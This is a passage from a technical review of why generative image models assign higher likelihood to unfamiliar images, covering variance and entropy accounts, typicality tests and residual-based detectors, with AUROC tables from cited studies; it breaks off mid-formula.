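The 2018 result has therefore changed little over eight years of better models. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, also found that a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels gave house numbers the higher likelihood. For the continuous flow, the 95% confidence interval on the first pair is 0.100 to 0.110. This interval accounts for random variation in the choice of test images but not for differences between training runs, because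 Bomatter and colleagues trained one flow per image set for these comparisons.

The successes have been reproduced less consistently. Scores for telling faces from CIFAR-10 photographs fell from 0.88 with an autoregressive model to between 0.50 and 0.64 with the newer models. The difference could come from the models or from how each group cropped and shrank the faces. CIFAR-100 is also hard to tell from CIFAR-10. The diffusion model of Heng and colleagues scored 0.521, and Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *EigenScore* that the two sets' likelihoods overlapped substantially. Thresholding fails here because the likelihoods are too similar, not because CIFAR-100 images receive higher ones.

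One of the original reversals did not recur with the residual flow, which generally gave FashionMNIST higher likelihoods than MNIST and separated them with an AUROC of 0.88. Glow had given the digits higher likelihoods, and the variational autoencoder mentioned earlier scored 0.165. Kim and Yoon enlarged these greyscale images to 32 by 32 pixels and copied them into three colour channels, which may have contributed to the difference. The outcome therefore depends on more than the pair of image sets.

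How often the rule fails depends heavily on which pairs of image sets one counts. Across 12 pairs, the diffusion likelihood of Heng and colleagues averaged 0.689, and only the two pairs with SVHN as the novel set fell below 0.5. This low failure count doesn't generalize, because researchers chose the image sets for being public and convenient, not for representing what a deployed system would meet. The experiments prove that the rule can fail badly, but they don't show how likely it is to fail on a particular stream of inputs.

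The near-perfect results with SVHN as the familiar set are also less impressive than they seem. Dauncey and colleagues trained models on each of four image sets and found that the choice of training set had surprisingly little effect on the order in which the models ranked the sets. As a rough check, the continuous flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives house numbers a higher likelihood than photographs in 89.5% of pairs. It could therefore be used to accept house numbers and reject photographs with an AUROC of 0.895, without ever training on a house number. Training on SVHN raises this to 0.980, so most of the apparent success doesn't depend on that training. For faces against photographs, the same comparison goes from 0.504 to 0.728, so training does matter, but a high AUROC in one direction is weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise its own data.

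### Altered copies of the same photographs

Image sets differ in sharpness, contrast, cropping and resizing as well as subject. Wang and colleagues found that a test based only on linear correlations between pixels separated most of their pairs of image sets, and concluded that such benchmarks mostly measure low-level differences. So when a model trained on CIFAR-10 assigns higher likelihood to SVHN images, the result can't show whether the model has learned about the objects in its training images, such as horses.

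Heng and colleagues showed that resizing alone can completely change a result. Their detector, which uses a diffusion model but not its likelihood, needed images of 64 by 64 pixels, so they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs, which blurred them, and shrank the larger CelebA faces. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC was 0.999. When they first shrank the faces to 32 by 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, it dropped to 0.502, because the detector had been separating blurred images from sharp ones.

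Altering images from a single set gives a cleaner comparison, because the subjects stay the same. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage. The CIFAR-10 flow of Bomatter and colleagues had an AUROC of 1.00 on all four kinds of random noise, but only 0.19 on reduced contrast, 0.20 on Gaussian blur and on zoom blur, and 0.26 on defocus and on motion blur. It usually assigned a blurred or low-contrast photograph a higher likelihood than an undamaged one. Eight of the 19 kinds scored below 0.5, and the average was 0.59. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, a 2024 paper, found the same pattern with Glow, whose likelihood was useful for detecting heavy noise but was too high for blurred images.

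Very little noise is enough to reverse the ranking. Kim and Yoon added Gaussian noise to images of house numbers and scored them with Glow networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Without noise, the house numbers tended to receive higher likelihoods than the training data, so the AUROC for detecting them by low likelihood was low. It approached 1, meaning near-perfect detection, once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, which is less than three of the 256 brightness levels. A person would hardly notice the difference.

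The same sensitivity affects familiar images. When Bomatter and colleagues pooled the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets and ranked the images by likelihood under the flow trained on CIFAR-10, the most likely images were simple ones with constant backgrounds. The images at both ends of the ranking came from CIFAR-10. A lower-tail threshold applied to this pool would therefore reject CIFAR-10 photographs first.

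## How lower variance and lower entropy raise likelihood

Even a density that fits the familiar data perfectly can give novel inputs a higher likelihood. Zhang and Wischik demonstrate this with two bell curves. Familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned this density exactly. Novel inputs follow a normal distribution with the same mean but a smaller standard deviation $s$. If $m(x)$ is the model's density, then

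$$\log m(x) = -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 x^2.$$

The average of $x^2$ is 1 for familiar inputs and $s^2$ for novel ones, so the average log-densities are

$$\text{familiar: } -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12, \qquad \text{novel: } -\tfrac12\log 2\pi - \tfrac12 s^2.$$

The average log-likelihood of novel inputs is higher by $(1-s^2)/2$, which is positive whenever $s$ is below 1. For $s = 0.5$ the difference is 0.375 nats (units of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits each). The likelihoods of the two sources still overlap heavily, and the lower-tail threshold has an AUROC of 0.295.

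The problem gets much worse with more dimensions. If each input consists of 3,072 independent numbers of this kind, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, the average log-density of novel inputs exceeds that of familiar ones by 1,152 nats, or 0.54 bits per dimension. That is about half the gap between house numbers and photographs under Glow. The standard deviation of the log-density grows more slowly, to about 39 nats for familiar inputs and 10 for novel ones. The AUROC is therefore practically zero, and a cut-off that flags 5% of familiar inputs catches essentially no novel ones.

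Zhang and Wischik conclude that the result is not a paradox, because these novel inputs are near the centre of the familiar distribution and so are not outliers. The example also breaks the condition that justified Bishop's rule, because novel inputs become relatively rarer, rather than more common, as the familiar density falls.

### Curvature and variance

Nalisnick and colleagues had already proposed a similar explanation for images. Let $P$ be the distribution of familiar data and $Q$ that of novel data. They approximate the model's log-density around a point $x_0$ by a quadratic:

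$$\log m(x) \approx \log m(x_0) + g^\top (x-x_0) + \tfrac12 (x-x_0)^\top H (x-x_0)$$

Here $g$ is the slope at $x_0$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. They then average this expression under $Q$ and under $P$ and subtract. If both distributions have mean $x_0$, the slope term vanishes and

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log m] \approx \tfrac12 \operatorname{Tr}\big[H(\Sigma_Q - \Sigma_P)\big],$$

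where $\Sigma_Q$ and $\Sigma_P$ are the covariance matrices. Around a peak the log-density curves downwards, so a source with less variance than the familiar data gets a higher average. For the two bell curves the formula is exact, since their log-density really is quadratic. The curvature is −1 in every dimension and the variances differ by −0.75, which again gives 1,152 nats.

Applying the formula to a flow requires its curvature, which depends on both parts of the log-likelihood, the latent term and the volume term. Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow's latent term was slightly lower for house numbers than for CIFAR-10 photographs, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed this difference. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) found that the volume term also dominated within CIFAR-10. Ranking the photographs by total log-likelihood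 gave almost the same order as ranking them by the volume term (a rank correlation of 0.9975), while the correlation with the latent term was only 0.588.

The volume term accounts for the reversal in an ordinary Glow, but the reversal also occurs when that term is constant. Nalisnick and colleagues showed this by training a constant-volume Glow, whose coupling layers shift numbers without scaling them. The remaining stretch comes from layers that mix the three colour values at each pixel with fixed weights, so it is the same for every image and can't affect the ranking. Images of house numbers still scored higher than the CIFAR-10 training images.

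*Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) gives a reason why removing the volume term doesn't help. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10, then simplified the photographs by averaging blocks of pixels, or made them more complex by adding noise. The latent density rose in all five flows, including the constant-volume Glow, as the images became simpler. The volume term also rose in the three flows where it can vary.

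A constant volume also simplifies the curvature, because only the latent term contributes. Nalisnick and colleagues inserted the measured pixel variances of the two image sets. Summed over the 1,024 pixel positions, with brightness scaled to run from 0 to 1, these were 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN's three colour channels and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10's. The predicted lead of the house numbers is

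$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[\,12.3\,\alpha_1^2 + 6.5\,\alpha_2^2 + 14.5\,\alpha_3^2\,\big],$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the latent bell curve and each $\alpha$ combines the colour-mixing weights for one channel. The weights enter only as squares, so the expression can't be negative whatever values training gives them. The sign also stays the same if a Laplace or logistic density replaces the latent bell curve.

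This expression does not depend on which image set the flow was trained on. It gives house numbers the higher likelihood even under a flow trained on house numbers, which matches the asymmetry in the experiments. It also fits the observation that neither averaging several Glow networks nor stopping training early removed the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues say that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. Under the ImageNet model, datasets with lower variance also had higher likelihood, with ImageNet highest in variance and lowest in likelihood, and SVHN lowest in variance and highest in likelihood.

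Greying an image moves every pixel value towards 128, the middle of the range, which shrinks the variance. In a direct test of whether lower variance raises likelihood, greying raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. This agrees with the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of variance, because greying also shrinks the differences between neighbouring pixels and lowers the entropy of the image set. For example, halving every pixel's distance from 128 reduces the entropy of a continuous density by exactly one bit per dimension.

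### Where the variance account breaks down

Nalisnick and colleagues call their expansion a crude approximation. It is accurate only near $x_0$, and a typical photograph is far from the average image. The means also differ by up to nearly 38 of the 256 brightness levels at some positions, which is more than half the standard deviation of a typical CIFAR-10 pixel. Osada and colleagues add that the analysis implicitly treats the latent and volume terms as consistent across image sets, but the terms differed considerably when they measured them.

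The constant-volume formula also treats both covariance matrices as diagonal, which ignores the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels. It sets the flow's second derivatives to zero, although neural networks compute the flow's shifts, which can be nonlinear. The sign is therefore fixed in the simplified formula, but not necessarily in every constant-volume flow. The formula does not cover an ordinary Glow, whose volume term varies from image to image.

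Like Kim and Yoon, Lu and colleagues found that adding faint Gaussian noise to SVHN's house numbers makes them less likely than CIFAR-10's photographs under a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10. But the noise raised SVHN's pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, so they conclude that differences in variance cannot explain the reversal. The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the change in pixel variance fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or about 1.6 brightness levels.

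That conclusion holds for variances compared pixel by pixel, but the general formula with full covariance matrices may still hold. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually almost equal, so the familiar data vary very little along some combinations of pixels, and a good density falls steeply in those directions. Under a Gaussian density, adding noise with a variance of 0.00004 lowers the log-likelihood by an average of one nat in every direction where the familiar data have a variance of 0.00002. With enough such directions, faint noise can reverse a likelihood ranking while barely changing the total variance.

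### The entropy identity

Faint noise can also raise the entropy of an image set a great deal, and entropy gives a more general account of the same effect. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, apply the identity that governs training to the novel data as well:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m] = -H(Q) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m).$$

For the familiar data, the average is $-H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m)$. Subtracting the second expression from the first yields the average lead of the novel inputs:

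$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\log m] - \mathbb{E}_P[\log m] = H(P) - H(Q) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m)$$

This decomposition is exact, unlike the expansion. In the example with 3,072 dimensions, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by $\log 2$ per dimension, so the entropy gap $H(P)-H(Q)$ is 2,129 nats. The model matches $P$ exactly, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m)$ is zero. The divergence of the novel inputs from the model, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,m)$, is $\log 2 + 0.125 - 0.5 = 0.318$ nats per dimension, or 977 in total. Subtracting this from the entropy gap gives 1,152 nats, as before.

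Under a perfect model, novel inputs have a higher average log-likelihood than the familiar data exactly when their entropy is lower by more than their KL divergence from the familiar data. Because the divergence is never negative, this can't happen if their entropy is at least as high as that of the familiar data. This also helps explain why the reversal tends to disappear when the familiar and novel datasets are swapped.

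A low-entropy source can also have a lower average log-likelihood than the training data if its centre is far enough from theirs. Moving the centre of the narrow bell curve from 0 to $\mu$ changes its average log-likelihood advantage to $(1-s^2-\mu^2)/2$ per dimension. With $s=0.5$, the advantage disappears once $\mu$ reaches about 0.87.

A higher average log-likelihood doesn't guarantee that most novel inputs score higher than most familiar ones. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem bound how often they do with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean. If the average log-likelihood of novel inputs is higher by $\Delta$ and the variances of the two log-likelihoods add up to $v$, a random novel input scores higher than a random familiar one with a probability of at least $1 - v/\Delta^2$. For the bell curves in 3,072 dimensions, this probability is at least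 99.8%.

For real images, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem inferred that CIFAR-10 has higher entropy than SVHN from its greater visual complexity, without measuring either entropy. The Glow scores of Nalisnick and colleagues put an upper bound on SVHN's entropy, because the average code length under any model is at least the entropy. The network trained on SVHN used 2.057 bits per dimension for house numbers, so their entropy is at most about that. Under the CIFAR-10 network their code is longer, and at least 0.332 bits per dimension of it is divergence. Even with this divergence, the house numbers have a shorter code than the photographs under that network. The scores don't separate the photographs' code length into entropy and imperfect fit.

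Compressed file size roughly approximates entropy. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà and colleagues (2019) found a correlation below −0.9 between compressed file size and likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10. Kamkari and colleagues later described simplicity by the number of directions in which images of a given kind can vary.

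Low entropy alone does not guarantee that a source's images get a high likelihood. A source that always produces the same image has zero entropy. If that image is a uniform mid-grey square, the CIFAR-10 network gives it a very high likelihood, but it would give a fixed picture of static a very low one. Since both sources have zero entropy, the difference comes entirely from their divergences from the model. The identity holds in both cases, but we can use it to rank sources only if we also know their divergences.

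Another limit that Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point to is that their argument assumes the two distributions have the same support. If photographs and house numbers never overlap, a perfect model of photographs gives house numbers a density of zero, the divergence is infinite, and no entropy gap can compensate. Real models give house numbers high, finite likelihoods, so they accept that poor fit may be part of the problem.

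### Raising the entropy of unfamiliar images

Kim and Yoon turned the identity into a correction for flows. A user can't control the divergence of unknown inputs, but adding noise to them raises their entropy. For Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $D$ dimensions, Kim and Yoon prove that the average lead of the familiar inputs is at least

$$\frac{D}{2}\log\!\big(e^{2H(Q)/D} + 2\pi e\,\sigma^2\big) - H(P) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,m).$$

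The bound rises with the noise variance. For the two bell curves with $s=0.5$, it becomes positive when that variance passes 0.75. At 0.75, the noisy novel inputs have the same distribution as the familiar ones. As the noise increases, the correction therefore makes the two sources indistinguishable before it puts them in the right order.

A detector can't add noise only to novel inputs, because it hasn't identified them yet. Kim and Yoon therefore scale the noise by each image's unfamiliarity, which they measure with a second network, a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet. They store this network's features for every familiar training image and find the highest cosine similarity $\lambda$ between a new image's features and the stored ones. They then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $0.4(1-\lambda)$ to the image and apply Bishop's rule to the flow's likelihood for the noisy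 version. The flow doesn't need retraining.

They tested the method with a residual flow on ten pairs of image sets. They also tried a variant that gives the flow only noise, with standard deviation $0.1(1-\lambda)$, and a detector that uses $\lambda$ without any flow. The scores are AUROCs.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Plain likelihood | Image plus noise | Noise only | Similarity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
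| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
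| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The correction beat plain likelihood on all ten pairs. It did so again with Glow, where the lowest result was 0.866, for house numbers against CIFAR-100. But the similarity score alone did as well or better on nine of the ten pairs in the table, and Kim and Yoon don't claim that the correction beats it. Most of the detection therefore seems to come from the ImageNet classifier rather than the flow.

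Kim and Yoon read the success of the noise-only variant as evidence that entropy, not image content, governs likelihood. A simpler reading is that the flow mostly converts $\lambda$ into another number, because the similarity score sets the strength of the noise and the flow assigns lower likelihood to stronger noise. In a separate experiment with pure noise, they found that entropy didn't fully explain the results. As the noise grew stronger, a Glow network trained on CelebA began to detect it at about the same level as one trained on SVHN, although they consider CelebA's entropy comparable to CIFAR-10's.

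The method also depends on a good similarity score. To simulate a weak one, Kim and Yoon drew $\lambda$ at random so that it separated familiar from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.76. On the three pairs with SVHN as the familiar set, the noisy likelihood then had an AUROC between 0.78 and 0.82. This was better than the weak similarity score but worse than plain likelihood, which had reached at least 0.995.

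## High density with little probability: typical sets and two-sided tests

In the example with two bell curves in 3,072 dimensions, the novel inputs have an average log-density 1,152 nats above that of the familiar ones. Familiar inputs vary around their average by only about 39 nats, so in practice none scores that high. A detector could therefore catch the novel inputs by flagging densities that are too high as well as too low.

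### Why samples avoid the peak

In many dimensions, samples from a distribution rarely fall in the region where its density is highest. The probability of a small region is its density times its volume, and there is almost no volume near the centre.

A standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions consists of $d$ independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Its log-density depends only on the distance from the centre:

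$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi - \tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2$$

The squared distance $\lVert x\rVert^2$ is a sum of $d$ independent squares, with mean $d$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2d}$. For $d = 3{,}072$, the mean is 3,072 and the standard deviation is about 78. Samples therefore lie near radius $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, and 95% of them fall between 54.0 and 56.8. The log-density at the centre is 1,536 nats above the average for samples, which is about 39 times the standard deviation of the samples' log-density.

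Halving both the radius and the thickness of a thin shell at radius 55.4 raises the density in it by a factor of about $10^{500}$, but shrinks its volume by a factor of $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$. The outer shell therefore holds more than $10^{424}$ times as much probability as the inner one. The novel inputs in the example lie in the inner shell, since halving the standard deviation halves their distance from the centre.

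In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that image models behave similarly. Their FashionMNIST model gave an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but they never saw the model generate one. Karczewski and colleagues also found blank images among the high-density images in diffusion models.

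### The typicality test

The typical set makes the idea of a shell precise. For a distribution $p$ with entropy $H$ and a small tolerance $\epsilon$, a batch of $N$ inputs is typical if

$$\left|\,-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(x_n) - H\,\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The probability that a batch of independent samples from $p$ meets this condition approaches 1 as $N$ grows. For a single sample from the standard Gaussian, the condition becomes $\tfrac12\,\big|\,d-\lVert x\rVert^2\,\big| \le \epsilon$, which describes a shell around radius $\sqrt d$. A single image is a batch of one, so the theorem about large $N$ doesn't apply to it directly. Nalisnick and colleagues reason that if the density is a product over many dimensions, the dimensions can serve as the separate samples.

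Their test works as follows:

1. Average the negative log-likelihood over the training set, and use the result as an estimate of the entropy.
2. Draw 50 batches of $M$ images, with replacement, from held-out familiar images. For each batch, compute the distance between its average negative log-likelihood and the entropy estimate.
3. Set the cut-off at the 99% quantile of these 50 distances.
4. Flag a new batch of $M$ images if its distance exceeds the cut-off.

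The cut-off in the third step is meant to give a false alarm rate of 1%. With only 50 distances, the 99% quantile is close to the largest of them, so the cut-off is rather noisy. The measured false alarm rates were between 0 and 5%.

This procedure differs from Bishop's rule only when there are enough dimensions. For single inputs from a standard Gaussian and a false alarm rate of 5%, a cut-off on the distance from the entropy starts to exclude the centre at eight dimensions. With fewer dimensions, it never flags an input for having a high density, so the two rules are the same.

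The average over training images in the first step estimates the entropy of the data plus the KL divergence from the data to the model, not the model's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues also tried averaging over images generated by the model, which does estimate the model's entropy, but this usually did no better and sometimes much worse. With a Glow network trained on FashionMNIST, the test using generated images detected no batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a set of letters in many typefaces, while the test using training images detected all of them. The version that works best therefore checks whether new images score like the training images, not whether they are typical samples from the model.

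The table gives the share of novel batches that the test flagged.

| Model | Familiar images | Novel images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
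| Glow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Autoencoder | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 37% | 94% | 96% |
| Autoencoder | FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The test detects most of the sets that Bishop's rule accepts, if each batch has enough images. Averaging over $M$ images reduces the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so a modest shift in likelihood becomes clear in a batch of ten. The bootstrap itself adds little, since an ordinary t-test for a difference in mean likelihood flagged 44% of the SVHN pairs and all batches of ten under the CIFAR-10 model.

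Testing inputs in batches is of limited use for protecting a classifier, because inputs often arrive one at a time and a batch may mix familiar and novel ones. On single images, a two-sided test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN had an AUROC of 0.69 with the autoregressive model of Wang and colleagues and 0.79 with the continuous flow of Bomatter and colleagues. Both results are far better than the one-sided rule's score of below 0.2, but the two-sided test still makes many errors.

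Larger batches don't help when the likelihoods match. PixelCNN gave NotMNIST letters and FashionMNIST clothes almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so the test flagged the letters no more often than the clothes. A test that instead compared the gradients of the same model's log-likelihood with respect to the pixels flagged every NotMNIST batch of ten, but only 27% of the MNIST batches of that size.

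Glow trained on CelebA failed in the same way on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The likelihood distributions of all three sets peaked at nearly the same value, and the average for the CIFAR images was closer to the entropy estimate than the average for held-out faces. No cut-off on the distance from that estimate can therefore reject the CIFAR images and still accept the faces. Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that the likelihood has a more fundamental limitation than their 2018 results had suggested.

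### Whether image densities concentrate

The Gaussian example works because the log-densities of samples concentrate, meaning that they all lie close to their average. Wang and colleagues knew of proofs of concentration only for two classes, neither of which covers natural images: log-concave distributions, whose log-density never curves upwards, and stationary ergodic processes, which are long sequences with the same statistics throughout.

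The argument fails for a simple mixture. Suppose half of the familiar inputs come from the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and half from the narrower one with standard deviation 0.5. Their log-densities form two tight clusters 2,129 nats apart, and the negative entropy lies midway between them, where there are practically no samples. The inputs that best satisfy the definition of typicality therefore lie in the gap between the two shells. Calibration on held-out data would still control the false alarm rate, but the test would accept everything in the gap.

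Recent measurements suggest that real images don't concentrate either. In *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) trained a network to output an image's log-density and used it to score 50,000 greyscale ImageNet test images of 64 by 64 pixels. The highest density was about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the lowest. For 50,000 samples from a Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the ratio would be roughly $10^{170}$.

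These are model estimates, and nobody knows the true density of photographs. Guth and colleagues checked them by training two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the two assigned nearly the same log-density to each image. The spread is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of training set, but both networks could share a bias.

The measurements support only part of the typicality argument. Images of very low density appear in a finite test set, so they must occupy a vastly larger volume than images of high density. Density is therefore a poor guide to how often a kind of image occurs, as in the Gaussian. But the densities of photographs are not nearly equal, so no thin shell contains almost all of them.

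The distribution of log-densities is also skewed, with a long tail of high-density images, usually small objects on a blank background, and a much shorter tail of low-density images full of fine texture. Guth and colleagues found that it closely follows a Gumbel distribution, which usually describes the maximum of many independent quantities rather than their sum. They saw the same skew on CelebA and CIFAR-10.

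When log-densities have a long upper tail, a two-sided test's false alarms are mostly familiar images of unusually high density. If log-densities follow a Gumbel distribution and the cut-off on distance from the mean gives 5% false alarms, about 97% of those false alarms are such images. This matches what Bomatter and colleagues saw when they pooled CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the typicality score rated CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most novel.

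A broad spread of familiar likelihoods can even reverse the ranking. On CIFAR-10 against CelebA, the typicality score of Bomatter and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.421. They note that the test can fail this way when the two sets' likelihoods overlap strongly and the novel set's are more concentrated. The likelihoods of novel images are then closer to the familiar average than those of familiar images are.

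### Whether the typical set is the right set

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary even when probability concentrates in it. They consider a long sequence of independent coin flips, each with a 75% chance of a one. The typical set consists of sequences with close to 75% ones. It contains a small fraction of the possible sequences but nearly all the probability, which is the usual reason for treating everything outside it as novel.

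The sequence of all ones is outside the typical set, although it is more probable than any sequence in the set. With 3,072 flips, it is $3^{768}$, or about $10^{366}$, times as probable as any one sequence with exactly 75% ones. Replacing one such sequence in the typical set with the all-ones sequence gives a set of the same size and higher probability, but a detector that used the new set would label an ordinary sequence novel. Being small and highly probable therefore doesn't single out the typical set. Its distinctive property is that its members are almost equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason why a detector should need that.

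For the Gaussian, the smallest region that holds 95% of the samples is a ball around the centre with a radius of about 56.6. A shell that leaves out 2.5% of the samples on each side has about 190,000 times the volume, because its outer radius is slightly larger and its hollow interior removes almost no volume. If novel inputs were spread uniformly, the ball would be the better choice because it would wrongly accept fewer of them by that factor.

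A detector can still flag everything within radius 50 with almost no false alarms, because fewer than one sample in $10^{13}$ from this Gaussian falls there. This is worthwhile if novel inputs sometimes fall in that region, and the experiments with house numbers and digits suggest that they do for image models. The justification then rests on a belief about where novel inputs lie, not on a property of the familiar distribution. Zhang and colleagues instead think the typicality test succeeds by correcting for errors in the fitted model, since they expect photographs and house numbers not to overlap at all.

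Their other objection is that familiar and novel inputs can have exactly the same distribution of likelihoods. Suppose we draw samples from a standard Gaussian in two dimensions and move each one onto the diagonal where both coordinates are equal, keeping its distance from the centre fixed. The samples now follow a different distribution, but their log-densities under the original Gaussian are unchanged, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test can detect the change. In 3,072 dimensions, the point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at radius $\sqrt{3072}$, so the typicality test rates it as perfectly typical.

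Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, for any score computed from a single input, there is some novel source whose scores have the same distribution as those of familiar data. A detector using that score can do no better than guess on that source. The typicality test is no worse than other tests in this respect. Nalisnick and colleagues had already stated that their test can fail when the typical set of the novel source lies inside that of the model, which is more likely when the model has high entropy. The practical importance of this limit depends on how often such sources occur. PixelCNN on NotMNIST and Glow on CelebA came close to this case, though no one had designed them to.

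### Testing the residuals for white noise

The point with all coordinates equal to 1 looks nothing like a Gaussian sample, because its coordinates have no random variation. A test can detect this if it examines the coordinates themselves instead of only their total. Wang and colleagues built such a test from the errors that a model makes when it predicts an image:

1. An autoregressive model predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones. Subtract the predicted mean from the actual value and divide by the standard deviation of the error.
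2. If the predictions are right, the resulting residuals for familiar images are white noise: they have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated with each other.
3. Estimate the correlation $\hat\rho_l$ between residuals that are $l$ steps apart, and compute the Box–Pierce statistic $Q = d\sum_l \hat\rho_l^{\,2}$.
4. Flag the image if $Q$ is large compared with its values on familiar images.

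For independent Gaussian residuals, each term contributes about 1 to $Q$. With $d = 3{,}072$, a correlation of 0.1 at one distance contributes about 31. To reduce noise, Wang and colleagues used only distances that correspond to pixels directly above one another. They expect errors in the model to affect the test less because it needs the model's predicted means but not its full density.

They also describe a source that the typicality test can't detect. Its first two residuals form a point on a circle of radius $\sqrt2$, and every later pair repeats them. The average squared residual is exactly 1, which matches typical noise, but residuals two steps apart are perfectly correlated.

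Wang and colleagues compared the test with a two-sided likelihood test, which measures how far an image's likelihood is from the median for familiar images. Their models were autoregressive networks and a plain Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The scores are AUROCs for single images.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Network, two-sided | Network, white noise | Gaussian, two-sided | Gaussian, white noise |
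|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.92 |

The white-noise test was better on five of the six pairs with each model. With the networks, it did much worse than the two-sided test on TinyImageNet against SVHN. The white-noise test never fell below 0.5, whereas the one-sided rule did on four pairs with both models. The Gaussian did surprisingly well, and beat the networks on five pairs when both used the white-noise test. It could serve as a first check that needs little compute, at least for differences in texture.

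Wang and colleagues conclude that the failure of likelihood thresholds doesn't prove that a model is badly calibrated, since another statistic from the same model can succeed. The white-noise test supports this less than it seems to, because it uses only the predicted means, and a model could predict means well and still assign badly wrong densities.

### Goodness of fit in the latent space

The test can also use the output of a normalizing flow, which maps familiar images to points that should follow a standard Gaussian. Each mapped image should then look like 3,072 independent samples from a bell curve, and the simplest check is whether the point lies about 55.4 from the origin. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, adapting a method from Choi and colleagues. With a Glow network trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only 9% of pairs of SVHN images and 35% of SVHN batches of 25. With one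 trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 96% of NotMNIST pairs but no MNIST batches.

Bomatter and colleagues (2026) test the individual coordinates in a method they call Signal in the Noise. It combines two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic checks whether the values $z_1,\dots,z_D$ of the mapped image follow a bell curve. With the values sorted in increasing order and $\Phi$ as the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, it is

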